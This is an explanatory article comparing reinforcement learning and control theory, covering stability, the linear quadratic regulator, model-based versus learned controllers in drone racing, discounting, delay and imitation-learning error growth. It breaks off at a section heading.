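# Open problems between reinforcement learning and control theory: feedback loops, safe autonomy and changing environments

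## What are the three open problems, and what does each field bring to them?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from the results of its past actions. Control theory is the branch of engineering and mathematics that designs rules for using measurements to steer systems such as aircraft, chemical plants and power grids. Both study how to choose a sequence of actions when each action changes the situation for the next. Both also draw on dynamic programming, Richard Bellman's method from the 1950s for breaking a long decision problem into single steps. But the two fields developed separately, with different notation and standards of success.

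In June 2018 Benjamin Recht, a machine learning and optimisation researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, ended his blog series *An Outsider's Tour of Reinforcement Learning* with three questions he placed on the border between the two fields. In the closing post, *Towards Actionable Intelligence*, he asked how to damp dangerous feedback loops in machine learning systems, how to build autonomous systems that are safe and reliably improve people's lives, and how to design systems that adapt on their own when their environment or task changes. He expected that answering them would require new work in machine learning and control together.

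His reasons concern how feedback changes data. In *Make It Happen* (2018), the post that opened the series, Recht points out that under feedback, every action shifts the distribution of observations. A model that predicted well on past data may therefore fail on data produced by its own decisions. A video recommender, for example, trains on clicks, and people can only click on what it showed them. Control engineers have worked with feedback for more than a century, but they usually start from equations of motion. Nobody has such equations for how a reader responds to a news feed, or how the pixels of a street scene relate to a cyclist's position. Machine learning can fit these relations from examples, but a good fit is little evidence of what will happen once the model starts to act.

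*A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the survey Recht released with the closing post, turns the agenda into three research challenges. The first is learning with humans in the loop, where many of the dangerous feedback loops arise. The second is merging perception with control, which safe autonomy depends on. The third is adaptive control, in which a controller adjusts its own parameters during operation to cope with a changing system. These challenges match the three open problems only loosely, since humans in the loop matter as much for self-driving cars as for social networks. Recht also treats any machine learning system in feedback with people as a reinforcement learning system, whatever its builders call it.

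The claim that the answers need both fields is an unproven judgement about tools. In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, a tutorial by researchers from both fields, Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) conclude that the fields work on the same underlying problem and differ mostly in assumptions and priorities. If so, either field could in principle develop the other's tools itself, but borrowing them is quicker, though it requires a common vocabulary.

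### States, policies and values

The state of a system is the list of numbers that determines, together with future actions and disturbances, what the system does next. For a car it might hold position, heading and speed. An action is whatever the driver or program can set, such as the steering angle. The dynamics are the rule that turns the present state and action into the next state. With time running in steps, control engineers write

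x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), e(t)),

where x is the state, u the action and e a disturbance such as a gust of wind. Reinforcement learning researchers usually write a probability p(s′ | s, a) instead, the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s.

A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to the action it takes. Control engineers call it a controller, a term that suits rules designed from a model, while "policy" suits rules learned from data. A system runs in open loop if the whole sequence of actions is fixed in advance. It runs in closed loop if a policy chooses each action after receiving the latest observation, so that each action changes what the policy observes next.

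A reward is a number that scores each step, and a cost is a reward with its sign reversed. The machine usually determines the dynamics, but the designer chooses the cost, and Recht describes choosing it well as something of an art.

These pieces make up a Markov decision process, the standard formal setting of reinforcement learning. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), a reward r(s, a) and, in the common version, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and the earlier history adds nothing. The value function of a policy gives the expected discounted reward from a state onwards:

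V(s) = E[r(0) + γr(1) + γ²r(2) + …].

Its mirror image in control is the cost-to-go J(s), the expected cost still to pay. Bellman's equation ties the value of each state to the value of the next. For a policy π that picks one action per state,

V(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γE[V(s′)].

In every state, an optimal policy picks the action that maximizes the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes later. A computer can compute this policy exactly when there are few states. But when a continuous state space is divided into a grid, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Bellman named this the curse of dimensionality, and researchers in both fields have put a good deal of work into getting around it.

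### Stability

A high expected reward does not by itself ensure that a system settles down. A system is stable if small deviations from a target stay small, and asymptotically stable if they also die out. Control theorists can't check this by following every possible trajectory, so they use a shortcut due to the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. A Lyapunov function U assigns each state an energy-like distance from the target, much like the height of a marble in a bowl. U is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and never rises along the closed loop, so that U(x(t+1)) ≤ U(x(t)). If U strictly falls whenever the state is off target, then under mild conditions the state converges to the target. Finding U is difficult, and no general recipe exists. Vernade and colleagues note that thousands of papers on adaptive control over three decades have dealt largely with constructing such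 functions.

The smallest useful example has a single number as its state, the deviation from a target:

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t).

Without any action the deviation grows by 20 per cent a step, and a deviation of 1 becomes 6.2 after ten steps. Let a controller push back in proportion to the deviation, u = −kx. The number k is its gain, the strength with which it responds. Substituting gives

x(t+1) = (1.2 − k)x(t),

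so everything depends on the closed-loop factor 1.2 − k. Deviations die out when this factor lies between −1 and 1, that is, when k lies between 0.2 and 2.2. In the table below, the last column adds up x² + u² over all future steps, starting from x = 1.

| Gain k | Factor 1.2 − k | First four states | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1, 1.2, 1.44, 1.73 | infinite |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 | 5.74 |
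| 0.7 | 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.13 | 1.99 |
| 0.79 | 0.41 | 1, 0.41, 0.17, 0.07 | 1.95 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2.44 |
| 2.1 | −0.9 | 1, −0.9, 0.81, −0.73 | 28.5 |
| 2.5 | −1.3 | 1, −1.3, 1.69, −2.20 | infinite |

With k = 0.7, each deviation is half the one before. With k = 2.5, the controller overshoots the target by more than the original error, and the swings grow. Stronger correction is therefore not always safer, and the same is true of much larger loops. Damping a loop means making deviations shrink at each pass, which here means bringing the factor 1.2 − k closer to zero. The function U(x) = x² is a Lyapunov function throughout the stable range, because each step multiplies it by (1.2 − k)², which is below 1.

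Real systems also suffer disturbances. Suppose a disturbance of size at most d enters at every step. The initial deviation still fades, but the state ends up within a band around the target, of half-width d/(1 − |1.2 − k|). For k = 0.7 that is 2d, and for k = 0.3 it is 10d. Both loops are stable, but the weakly damped one can amplify a persistent disturbance five times as much. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on work that combines the two fields, gives the general form of this property, called input-to-state stability, with one term that depends on the starting point and decays, and another that depends on the size of the disturbance and remains.

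They also distinguish stability from safety, by which they mean that the system respects its constraints at every moment. With a gain of k = 2.1, for example, the loop is stable, but its first step moves the state from 1 to −0.9. If there were a wall at −0.5, the machine would hit it before settling.

### Where the best policy is also a stable one

Which stable gain is best depends on the cost. The linear quadratic regulator, or LQR, is the problem of controlling a linear system, x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), at the least total of the quadratic costs xᵀQx + uᵀRu. The matrix Q sets the price of deviations and R the price of action. For known A and B, and under standard technical conditions, the problem has an exact solution: the best policy is u = −Kx, with

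K = (R + BᵀMB)⁻¹BᵀMA,

where the matrix M solves an equation named after the mathematician Jacopo Riccati. Recht uses LQR as a test bed because it is about the simplest control problem that is not trivial, and a learning method that fails on it probably has a flaw that harder problems would only hide.

For the one-number system, with both prices set to 1, the solution takes a few lines. Guess that the cost-to-go has the form J(x) = Mx². Bellman's equation without a discount then reads

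Mx² = min over u of [x² + u² + M(1.2x + u)²].

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −1.2Mx/(1 + M). Substituting this back gives M² − 1.44M − 1 = 0, whose only positive solution is M ≈ 1.95. The best gain is therefore k = 1.2M/(1 + M) ≈ 0.79, and the closed-loop factor is about 0.41. The minimum is quite flat, so using k = 0.7 instead raises the cost by less than 2 per cent.

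Nothing in this calculation asked for stability, but stability came with it. Along the path of the optimal policy the cost-to-go falls at each step by exactly the cost just paid:

J(x(t+1)) − J(x(t)) = −(x(t)² + u(t)²) ≤ 0.

From x = 1, for instance, one step lowers J from 1.95 to 0.32, and that fall of 1.63 matches the cost of the step, 1² + 0.79² ≈ 1.63. So J is zero at the target, positive elsewhere and always falling, which makes it a Lyapunov function. Vernade and colleagues give the same argument for the general LQR, and it is the clearest link between the fields. In this problem, the value function that a reinforcement learning researcher computes to find good actions is also a Lyapunov function that a control theorist can use to certify that the loop is stable.

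This argument for using the value function as a Lyapunov function requires costs to be summed without a discount, because with γ below 1 the subtraction leaves an extra term that can be positive. The function must also be the true cost-to-go. A neural network trained to approximate it is at most a candidate Lyapunov function, and someone still has to check that it decreases at every state that matters.

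### Learning when the equations are missing

Now suppose the engineer does not know the number 1.2. In the model-based approach, she applies test actions, records how the state responds, fits the missing number by least squares and computes a gain from the fitted model. Control engineers call the fitting step system identification. Computing the gain as if the estimate were exact is called certainty equivalence.

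In the model-free approach she never estimates 1.2. She can use policy search, which means running the loop with one gain, adding up the cost, trying a slightly different gain and continuing in the direction that lowers the total. Or she can learn a table or function Q(x, u), the expected future cost of taking action u in state x and acting optimally afterwards, and then always take the action with the lowest Q. The widely used actor-critic methods combine the two by training a policy (the actor) on the estimates of a learned value function (the critic). "Model-free" only means without a model of the dynamics. Recht stresses that the chosen form of the policy or of Q is itself a modelling assumption, as the restriction to u = −kx is here.

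Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model differently. The controller plans a short way ahead, takes the first step of the plan, observes the result and plans again. Replanning matters because it lets feedback compensate for the model's error. For example, a planner's model might have 1.1 where the real system has 1.2. If the planner computes the best long plan from x = 1 and carries it out without observing the results, the deviation falls to about 0.27 in three steps, then grows past 4.7 by step twenty. If it replans at every step, with the same wrong model and a long horizon, the deviation roughly halves each time.

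It does not absorb every error. Recht warns of the case in which an unstable part of the system looks stable in the data, so that the computed controller corrects it too weakly. This can happen in the one-number system when the penalty on action is large. With the penalty raised to 1,000, the correct gain is about 0.37. An engineer who had estimated 0.9 instead of 1.2 would compute a gain of about 0.005, because a system that settles by itself needs very little control. The real deviation would then grow by more than 19 per cent a step. She could avoid this by estimating how wrong her figure might be and choosing a design that works across the whole range. Statistics from machine learning can supply the range, and robust control, the part of control theory concerned with model error, can supply the design.

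The two approaches already overlap. Schoellig and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning methods that search ahead with a learned model before each action are a form of model predictive control. A learned value function can also estimate the reward beyond the planning horizon. With a longer horizon, that function can be less accurate, but the model has to predict accurately further ahead.

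### Two research cultures

Much of what still separates the fields is habit, which Vernade and colleagues trace to where each field tested its ideas. Reinforcement learning developed mostly in simulators, where a program can fail millions of times without harm. Its researchers measure how fast an algorithm converges, how many samples it needs and how well it scores on shared benchmarks. Many of them accept computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods with a lot of computing power eventually beat hand-built expertise. Control theory came out of engineering, where the system being controlled is real and a failed experiment may destroy it. A valuable contribution in control theory typically comes with a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that the closed loop is stable or stays within its limits. Most reinforcement learning researchers aim for the optimal policy.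 Control engineers have tended to put stability first and regard optimality as a luxury, partly because they have seen designs that were optimal on paper but too fragile to use.

A certificate holds for a model, and applies to the machine only as far as the model and its error bounds fit. A benchmark score holds only for the simulator and the runs that produced it. The comparison of methods by Schoellig and colleagues shows a trade-off between prior knowledge and guarantees. Model-free reinforcement learning needs little prior knowledge, roughly a reward and a definition of states and actions, but has no built-in guarantee about the closed loop. Fitting a linear model and designing a robust controller for it can guarantee stability and constraint satisfaction, but the engineer must know beforehand that the system is close to linear where it operates, or which nonlinear terms to include.

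The research habits of reinforcement learning and control theory are converging. Schoellig and colleagues count 182 papers since 2016 in a single conference's sessions on learning-based control. Only 38 of them came with open-source code, which makes it hard for outsiders to check or compare the results.

For feedback loops, control theory offers the analysis above: find the gain of the loop, see whether deviations grow or shrink, and add damping. But it lacks a model of the dynamics, f, when the loop runs through people, because the dynamics then include how they react. Recht thought this might be the most daunting of his challenges. One approach he describes treats each person as solving their own optimal control problem, which narrows down what they might do. But people are bad at stating their objectives, so a program has to infer them from behaviour, and its errors then enter the loop.

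Safe autonomy has a different gap, because most of the theory in this section assumes that the controller receives the state, while a self-driving car receives camera images. In slides for a 2019 talk, *From Learning and Control to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Recht observed that nearly all the successes of machine learning were in prediction. He suggested that a control system could use it as a sensor that turns images into state estimates, and as a forecaster inside MPC. He also remarked that most deep reinforcement learning algorithms did not really work. That is less true now, and Schoellig and colleagues cite learned policies that race drones and control four-legged robots. But his question of how to build trustworthy autonomy on uncertain perception is still open. Control theory has ways to keep a system within limits, such as safety filters, which check a policy's proposed action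 and change it if necessary, but a filter can fail if the state estimate it relies on is wrong.

Of the three problems, adaptation is the one control theory has worked on longest. Engineers were building self-adjusting controllers for aircraft and industrial plants by the 1960s. Reinforcement learning added regret, a measure of how much worse the learner performs while learning than the best policy in hindsight. Recht writes that in the usual reinforcement learning experiment the learner can return to the simulator as often as it likes, whereas an adaptive controller gets a single run and can't start over after a mistake. To learn quickly, the controller must disturb the system enough to produce informative data, but the same disturbances push the system away from its target. In 2026, Vernade and colleagues still listed as an open problem how to explore efficiently, stably and safely at the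 same time.

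## Do learned policies or model-based controllers work better on real machines?

In 2018 the evidence favoured model-based controllers. Recht tested both approaches on two small LQR problems, where the lowest achievable cost is known, so he could measure how far each method's cost exceeded it.

In the first problem, a force pushes a mass along a line, and the controller has to bring it to rest at a target. Recht applied random forces in a single ten-step trial, fitted a linear model that was correct to three digits, and computed a nearly optimal controller from it. Least-squares policy iteration, a model-free method that fits a Q-function, needed no more data. Policy gradient randomises the actions and then shifts the policy towards those that got more reward. It needed thousands of times as much data, even though it had only two parameters to find.

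The second problem was a toy version of cooling a data centre. Without cooling, three heat sources drift away from their target temperature by about 1 per cent a step, and cooling is expensive. The controller computed from the fitted model often failed to stabilise the system, because a small error in the model can make an unstable source look stable. A robust design avoided this. Even with ten times as much data, the model-free methods ended far from a good solution, and least-squares policy iteration did worse than random search.

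Recht attributes the difference to how much information each method extracts from the same experience. If the state has d numbers, each step gives d equations for fitting a model, but only one for fitting a Q-function. Policy search uses only the rewards. Policy gradient can also slow down when rewards change in ways that don't affect the ranking of policies. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Recht calculates that subtracting a million from each makes the method a million times slower.

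### Random search on simulated robots

Problems with two or three state variables are a narrow test. The usual harder test was a set of simulated walking, hopping and swimming robots in the MuJoCo physics engine. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) looked for the simplest model-free method that could handle these tasks. Their policy was a single matrix M that turns the state into an action, u = Mx, with no neural network. The algorithm runs one episode with a small random change added to M and another with the same change subtracted. It repeats this for several random changes, then moves M by their average, with each change weighted by the difference in reward between its two episodes. The full version also rescales the state variables and the step size, and ignores the least promising changes.

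On the one-legged Hopper, this method reached the target score in 1,973 episodes on average, against 10,000 for TRPO, a popular method that trained a neural network. On the two-legged Walker2d it was slower than TRPO, with 24,000 episodes against 14,250. On Half-Cheetah, a newer method called soft actor-critic earned more than twice as much reward as this method after ten million steps. Mania and colleagues took the figures for the other methods from earlier papers, which used between three and six random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in a run), so small differences mean little. Still, linear policies reached high scores on all six tasks, which suggests the tasks were easier than researchers had thought.

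Because the method needed little computation, Mania and colleagues could repeat it with 100 random seeds, when fewer than ten was normal. It succeeded about 70 per cent of the time on five of the tasks but only 20 per cent on Walker2d. Some of the humanoids hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl. The scores were also a weak guide to whether a humanoid had learned to walk, because it received 5 points for every time step it stayed upright. Standing still for 1,000 time steps earned nearly 5,000 points, and one earlier paper had set its success threshold at 2,500.

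They also ran random search 100 times on the data-centre problem, and fitting a model still needed orders of magnitude less data. Recht added that the MuJoCo tasks were first built to test a form of MPC. By 2012 this form of MPC kept the simulated humanoid upright even with a poor model, and he thought the humanoid's gait looked considerably better than the gaits popular reinforcement learning methods produced.

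### Ball-in-a-cup and the example of Go

*What We've Learned to Control* (Recht, 2020) compares two robots that Recht had seen in workshop videos, both of which caught a ball in a cup. Martin Riedmiller presented DeepMind's system, which learned by reinforcement learning on the robot itself. It used two cameras and a cup the size of a wastepaper basket, and training took three days. Francesco Borrelli presented a system that used one camera, simple Newtonian physics and model predictive control, and it worked with a standard-sized cup. Recht could not see why anyone who had watched only these two videos would commit entirely to deep reinforcement learning.

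This example is weak evidence for comparing the methods, because the set-ups differed and Recht gives no success rates. But it does show how useful a model is when every attempt has to happen on hardware. Borrelli's controller used Newton's laws to predict how the ball would move, while DeepMind's robot trained for three days.

Recht also doubted that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was a good guide for robotics. It had led researchers to hope that a robot could learn a value function and then simply pick the highest-valued action at each step, which he thought clearly did not work. But Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, does not play that way either. During a game it searches many moves ahead and uses its trained network to evaluate the positions where the search stops. The network can also choose moves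 by itself, but not accurately enough to be used alone. MPC with a learned estimate of the remaining cost has nearly the same design. Bertsekas adds that long lookahead is now believed to contribute more to the strength of such programs than the trained network does. If so, the success in Go also supports MPC.

### A learned policy beats champion pilots

The strongest evidence for learned policies then came from drones that don't plan ahead in flight. In drone racing, pilots steer small quadcopters through gates at over 100 km/h, guided by video from an onboard camera. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) raced their system, Swift, against three human champions on a 75-metre lap with seven gates. The humans had a week to practise. Swift won 15 of 25 races, and its fastest time was half a second better than the best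 human time. It lost four races by hitting the opponent, four by hitting a gate and two because it was slower.

Swift's policy is a small two-layer neural network, trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator with rewards for progress towards the next gate and for keeping that gate in the camera's view. A separate system combines camera and motion-sensor data into an estimate of the drone's position, speed and orientation, and the network receives this estimate instead of images. Unlike the human pilots, Swift can measure its own acceleration, and it reacts in 40 milliseconds, while expert pilots take about 220. However, its camera delivers a quarter as many images per second as theirs.

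The races show that a learned policy can perform at the highest human level on a physical machine, but not that it beats a model-based controller. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore also compared Swift with planning and MPC in simulation. With simplified dynamics and perfect knowledge of the drone's state, the classical methods did as well or better, but their performance collapsed when those assumptions failed.

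### Three controllers on the same drone

Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, directly compared two classical methods with a learned policy on one track with one type of drone. The first classical method, trajectory tracking, takes hours to compute the fastest possible flight in advance, including where the drone should be at each instant, and then uses MPC to follow it. The second, contouring control, also starts from a planned path, but its MPC sets the drone's speed along that path during the flight. All three methods used the same simple model of the drone, the classical methods for planning and control and the learned policy for training.

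The table gives average lap times and success rates. The simulated tests used 50 starting positions and a delay of 40 milliseconds. In the simple model, thrust and drag also varied randomly.

| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| More realistic simulator | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
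| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

On the simple model, the classical methods were faster than the learned policy but failed more often. In the other two tests, the learned policy was faster and more reliable.

The zeros understate how well trajectory tracking can perform. It crashed the real drone right after launch because its plan used full thrust. In earlier work, trajectory tracking with a lower thrust limit had completed every lap in 6.12 seconds, and a contouring controller that an expert tuned for reliability had averaged 5.8 seconds. The learned policy's lap times were roughly 8 to 13 per cent shorter than those of these cautious controllers. The learned policy finished less often than the slow tracker, though it later completed all 15 of its laps on a more powerful drone.

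### Does the advantage come from the objective?

Song and colleagues trace the difference to what each method optimises. The classical pipeline splits the task into a planned path and a controller that follows it. The controller is optimised to stay close to the plan, which can become a bad guide as soon as the drone departs from it. Suppose a drone flying at 20 metres a second falls 40 milliseconds behind schedule, which puts it 0.8 metres behind its planned position. The controller acts to close the gap, but the fastest plan already uses all the available thrust, so the drone may cut a corner and hit a gate. Contouring control relaxes the timetable but keeps the path. The learned policy follows neither a timetable nor a path, so a drone pushed sideways by a gust can head for the next gate from wherever it is.

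Two experiments support this. Song and colleagues first trained a policy with the same tracking cost that MPC minimises. It followed the plan less accurately than MPC did, and both performed worse in the realistic simulator, so reinforcement learning was not the better optimiser. They then changed only the objective, keeping the same learning algorithm. The policy trained to track the plan failed in the realistic simulator, while the one rewarded for progress towards the gates passed through every gate. They trained neither policy on randomly varied dynamics, so that technique cannot explain the difference.

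The progress reward at each step is the distance by which the drone has moved closer to the centre of the next gate, minus a small penalty for fast rotation:

r(k) = ‖g(k) − p(k−1)‖ − ‖g(k) − p(k)‖ − 0.01‖ω(k)‖,

where g is the centre of the gate, p the drone's position and ω its rate of rotation. A collision costs 10 points and finishing earns 10. This is still a substitute for lap time, which Song and colleagues avoided because it gives feedback too rarely. On the way to a gate, the progress terms add up to the distance between start and finish, whether the drone flies fast or slowly. The incentive for speed comes from discounting, which makes earlier progress worth more, and from the limited length of an episode. So the policy also optimises a proxy, but one that leaves it free to choose its path.

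The experiments don't include MPC with the progress reward. Song and colleagues say that classical optimal control cannot handle this reward because it isn't convex, which means an optimiser can get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. But some forms of MPC simulate many random plans and choose the one with the highest score, which doesn't require a convex objective. Testing one of these on the same drone would help separate the benefit of the objective from the benefit of training in advance, since MPC has to find its answer within milliseconds and can only look a short way ahead.

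The explanation also accounts for Recht's opposite result. In LQR, the quadratic cost is the task itself, and an engineer with a good model can minimise it exactly, so there is no need to split the problem. Recht also treated samples as scarce, whereas Song and colleagues could generate as many as they liked in a simulator. Learning should therefore work better when the objective is hard to optimise during operation and a good simulator exists. A fitted model is the better choice when a simple cost captures the task or when every trial has to run on the machine.

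Learning is likely to suit walking robots, because their equations of motion change whenever a foot touches the ground. Schoellig and colleagues (2026) credit realistic synthetic data and massively parallel computing with extending deep reinforcement learning to complex, non-smooth systems like these. Song and colleagues cite four-legged robots that learned to cross rough terrain, but they also list the Atlas humanoid and MIT's four-legged Cheetah 3 among the successes of optimal control. These robots and their tasks differ, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the objective as the drone experiment did.

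### How much of the learned success comes from models?

Both racing policies came from model-free algorithms, but they were trained in simulators that model the physics of a quadcopter. Swift's simulator computes the forces and torques from the propellers and the air, and the delay in the motors. The training algorithm receives only the simulated flights, not the equations behind them. The drone results therefore compare using a model to plan during the flight with using one to train a policy beforehand.

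Swift needed data from real flights as well as a detailed simulator. Kaufmann and colleagues flew the real drone while a motion-capture system recorded its true position. They then fitted statistical models of two errors: the difference between simulated and real motion, and the difference between estimated and true position. They added both models to the simulator and trained the policy further. These corrections are specific to the drone, the track and the sensors, so a new setting may require new flights.

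Song and colleagues did not need to train their policy further on real flights. But they had carefully measured the drone's physical properties and its delay, and 36 motion-capture cameras gave the policy almost perfect information about the drone's position during flight. In both projects the policy set only the total thrust and the rates of rotation, and a conventional low-level controller carried out these commands. Human pilots use the same interface, which Song and colleagues say also narrows the gap between simulator and reality.

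### Which of Recht's doubts still stand?

Recht concluded in 2018 that, for continuous control, machine learning seemed better suited to fitting models than to controlling machines directly. In 2020, his impression was that MPC looked like an Olympic sprinter next to deep reinforcement learning. Drone racing has since made both views outdated, at least for a task with a good simulator. His advice to fit models was still sound, because Swift depended on fitted models of its simulator's errors.

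The amount of data needed is still a concern when a policy learns on the machine itself. Song and colleagues needed only ten minutes to train the policy that beat three champions in time trials, but their simulator can run hundreds of drones in parallel. Early in training, most of the simulated flights ended in a collision with a gate or the ground. That many crashes would make this training impractical with real drones, and many machines have no simulator accurate enough to use instead.

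Recht's worry about reliability also remains. In 2020 he used aerospace engineering as his standard, where acceptable failure rates are around one in a billion. Swift lost four of its 25 races by hitting a gate. It had not learned to recover from a crash, and its perception could fail when the lighting changed. Human pilots coped with both. MPC does not automatically meet the aerospace standard either, as the crashes of the two classical controllers show. But engineers can write limits on speed or position directly into MPC's optimisation, whereas a collision penalty in training only makes crashes less likely.

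## Why can a policy that earns high reward still be unstable?

A training score measures how well a policy did under the reward function, timing and data used in training. Stability depends on whether deviations die out when the policy runs in the real feedback loop. A policy can score well and still be unstable because the score gives too little weight to the distant future, because the real loop has longer delays than the simulated one, or because the training data leave out the states that the policy's own errors lead to. The learning process can also diverge before it produces a usable policy.

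### Discounting can make instability optimal

The proof that an optimal LQR policy is stable relies on adding up future costs without a discount. If we add a discount factor of 0.1 to the earlier system, x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) with cost x² + u² at each step, the same calculation gives J(x) = Mx² with M ≈ 1.15, a gain of about 0.12 and a closed-loop factor of about 1.08. This policy has the lowest possible discounted cost, but under it a deviation of 1 grows to about 2.1 in ten steps and to more than 1,500 in a hundred. The cost grows by only 16 per cent per step, while the discount cuts its weight tenfold, so the growth hardly affects the total discounted cost.

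A discount factor of 0.1 is extreme. In this system any value above about 0.16 gives a stable optimal policy, and values such as 0.99 are common in practice. But the threshold rises with the penalty on u². If the penalty increases from 1 to 1,000, the discount factor has to exceed 0.83. For a system that drifts by only 1 per cent a step, the threshold approaches 0.99 as the penalty grows.

Bellman's equation also gives a general test. With a discount factor γ, the cost-to-go J falls from one step to the next exactly when

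cost now > (1 − γ)J(x).

Suppose the immediate cost is positive whenever the state is off target, and J is never more than C times that cost. Then, under the usual technical conditions, J is a Lyapunov function for any γ above 1 − 1/C. In the example, C is at most 1.95, the undiscounted value of M, so any γ above 0.49 guarantees stability. This bound is conservative, since a γ of 0.16 is enough. With the action penalty at 1,000, the bound rises to about 0.998.

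*Reinforcement learning for control* (Buşoniu, de Bruin and colleagues, 2018), a survey for control engineers, reports a similar result by Romain Postoyan and colleagues that discounting can make deterministic nonlinear systems unstable unless γ is close enough to 1. Reinforcement learning researchers discount anyway because it keeps values finite and helps their algorithms converge. Without a discount, every unstable policy in the example has an infinite cost, so if learning starts from one, the cost doesn't show whether a small change helped. Control engineers usually avoid this by starting from a rough model and a controller that already stabilises it.

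Capping the reward can have a similar effect to discounting. If the penalty for a deviation of 1,000 is no larger than the penalty for a deviation of 10, maximizing reward does little to prevent the larger one. Control engineers therefore normally let the penalty grow without limit.

### Delay turns correction into overshoot

Sensors, computers and motors all take time. Suppose the controller still applies a gain k, but receives each state one step late:

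x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − kx(t−1).

Substituting x(t) = zᵗ gives z² − 1.2z + k = 0. Deviations die out only if both roots have magnitude less than 1, which requires 0.2 < k < 1. Without the delay, a gain of 1.1 removes nine tenths of a deviation in each step. With the delay and the same gain, a system that starts at 1 after resting at 0 goes through 1, 1.2, 0.34, −0.91, −1.47, −0.76, 0.70 and 1.68. The swings grow because the controller keeps correcting for a deviation that has already changed.

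| Delay in steps | Gains that keep the loop stable |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 to 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 to 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.2 to 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.2 to 0.27 |
| 5 | none |

The optimal gain without delay, 0.79, keeps the system stable with one step of delay but not with two. This gain would still earn the best possible score in a simulator that left out the delay.

Control engineers measure this kind of reserve with margins. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's response could strengthen before the loop becomes unstable. For k = 0.79, it is about 2.8 without delay but only about 1.3 with one step of delay. The delay margin is the longest extra delay the loop can tolerate. Lowering the gain to 0.5 extends it from one step to two, but raises the cost by about 26 per cent when there is no delay. Even an optimal controller can have arbitrarily small margins when it has to estimate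 the state from noisy measurements, as John Doyle showed in 1978.

One remedy is to measure the delay and include it in training, as both drone-racing teams did. Another is to give the policy a record of its recent actions. In the example, the policy can then compute the present state from the previous one, using x(t) = 1.2x(t−1) + u(t−1), and respond as if there were no delay. How well this works depends on how accurately the coefficient 1.2 is known.

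When engineers know only the size of an error, they can use the small-gain condition. A component's gain is the most it can amplify a signal. If two stable components feed into each other and the product of their gains is below 1, the loop is stable. The loop with k = 0.7 and no delay at most doubles a lasting disturbance, so its gain is 2. If a modelling error adds a disturbance of up to ε times the state, the loop remains stable as long as 2ε < 1, which means the true coefficient must differ from 1.2 by less than 0.5. With k = 0.3, the gain is 10 and the error has to stay below 0.1.

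The small-gain condition ignores the sign and timing of the error, so it rejects some stable loops. With k = 0.3, a one-step delay changes the action by up to 0.6 times the largest recent state. Multiplying by 10 gives 6, far above the limit of 1, but the table shows that this loop is stable. Schoellig and colleagues list small-gain design among the methods that work with neural network models. The gain then comes from a bound on how quickly the network's output can change with its input.

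### Small imitation errors can grow exponentially

Many robots learn from demonstrations instead of rewards, which is called imitation learning. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, fits a policy to recorded pairs of states and expert actions. The policy's score is its error on states the expert visited. But a small error in an action leads to a slightly different state, where the policy may make a larger error, a problem known as compounding error.

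Such errors can grow even when the system is stable, both by itself and under the expert's control. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove this by constructing systems in which the effects of any disturbance fade exponentially in both cases. For any learner that returns a smooth policy reacting only to the present state, there is such a system on which the error in operation is at least proportional to 1.05ᴴ times the achievable training error, up to a cap, where H is the number of steps. That factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The result also covers policies with added noise, provided the noise does not depend on the state.

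The core of the proof is a pair of systems that look identical in the demonstrations. Each has two state variables, p and q, and an action on each of them. For one choice of their constants, p changes as follows:

system 1: p(t+1) = 1.5p(t) + 0.75q(t) + u(t)

system 2: p(t+1) = −0.875p(t) + 0.75q(t) + u(t)

In the demonstrations p is always zero, and both experts apply u = −0.75q to keep it at zero. A learner can copy this exactly, but it has to guess how to respond when p is not zero. If it adds a term ap to the action, p is multiplied by 1.5 + a in system 1 and by −0.875 + a in system 2. System 1 is stable only for a between −2.5 and −0.5, and system 2 only for a between −0.125 and 1.875. These ranges don't overlap, so no value of a stabilizes both systems.

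Ignoring p by setting a = 0 does not prevent the instability. System 1 is stable without control because p and q pull each other back, but the copied action −0.75q cancels q's effect on p. Any error in p then grows by half at every step. The full proof adds a nonlinear part that the learner can fit only approximately, which pushes p slightly off zero. More demonstrations reduce this initial error but do not change its growth rate.

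With discrete actions, such as chess moves or words, earlier theory had found at most polynomial growth. A learner can match an expert's chess move exactly most of the time, but its steering angle will nearly always be slightly off. The new result is for the worst case, so it shows that such systems exist but not how often robots encounter them. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system built from the proof, a cloned policy did worse in operation as its validation error fell. In long runs, random actions did better than all the learned policies.

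### Fewer corrections, or more varied demonstrations

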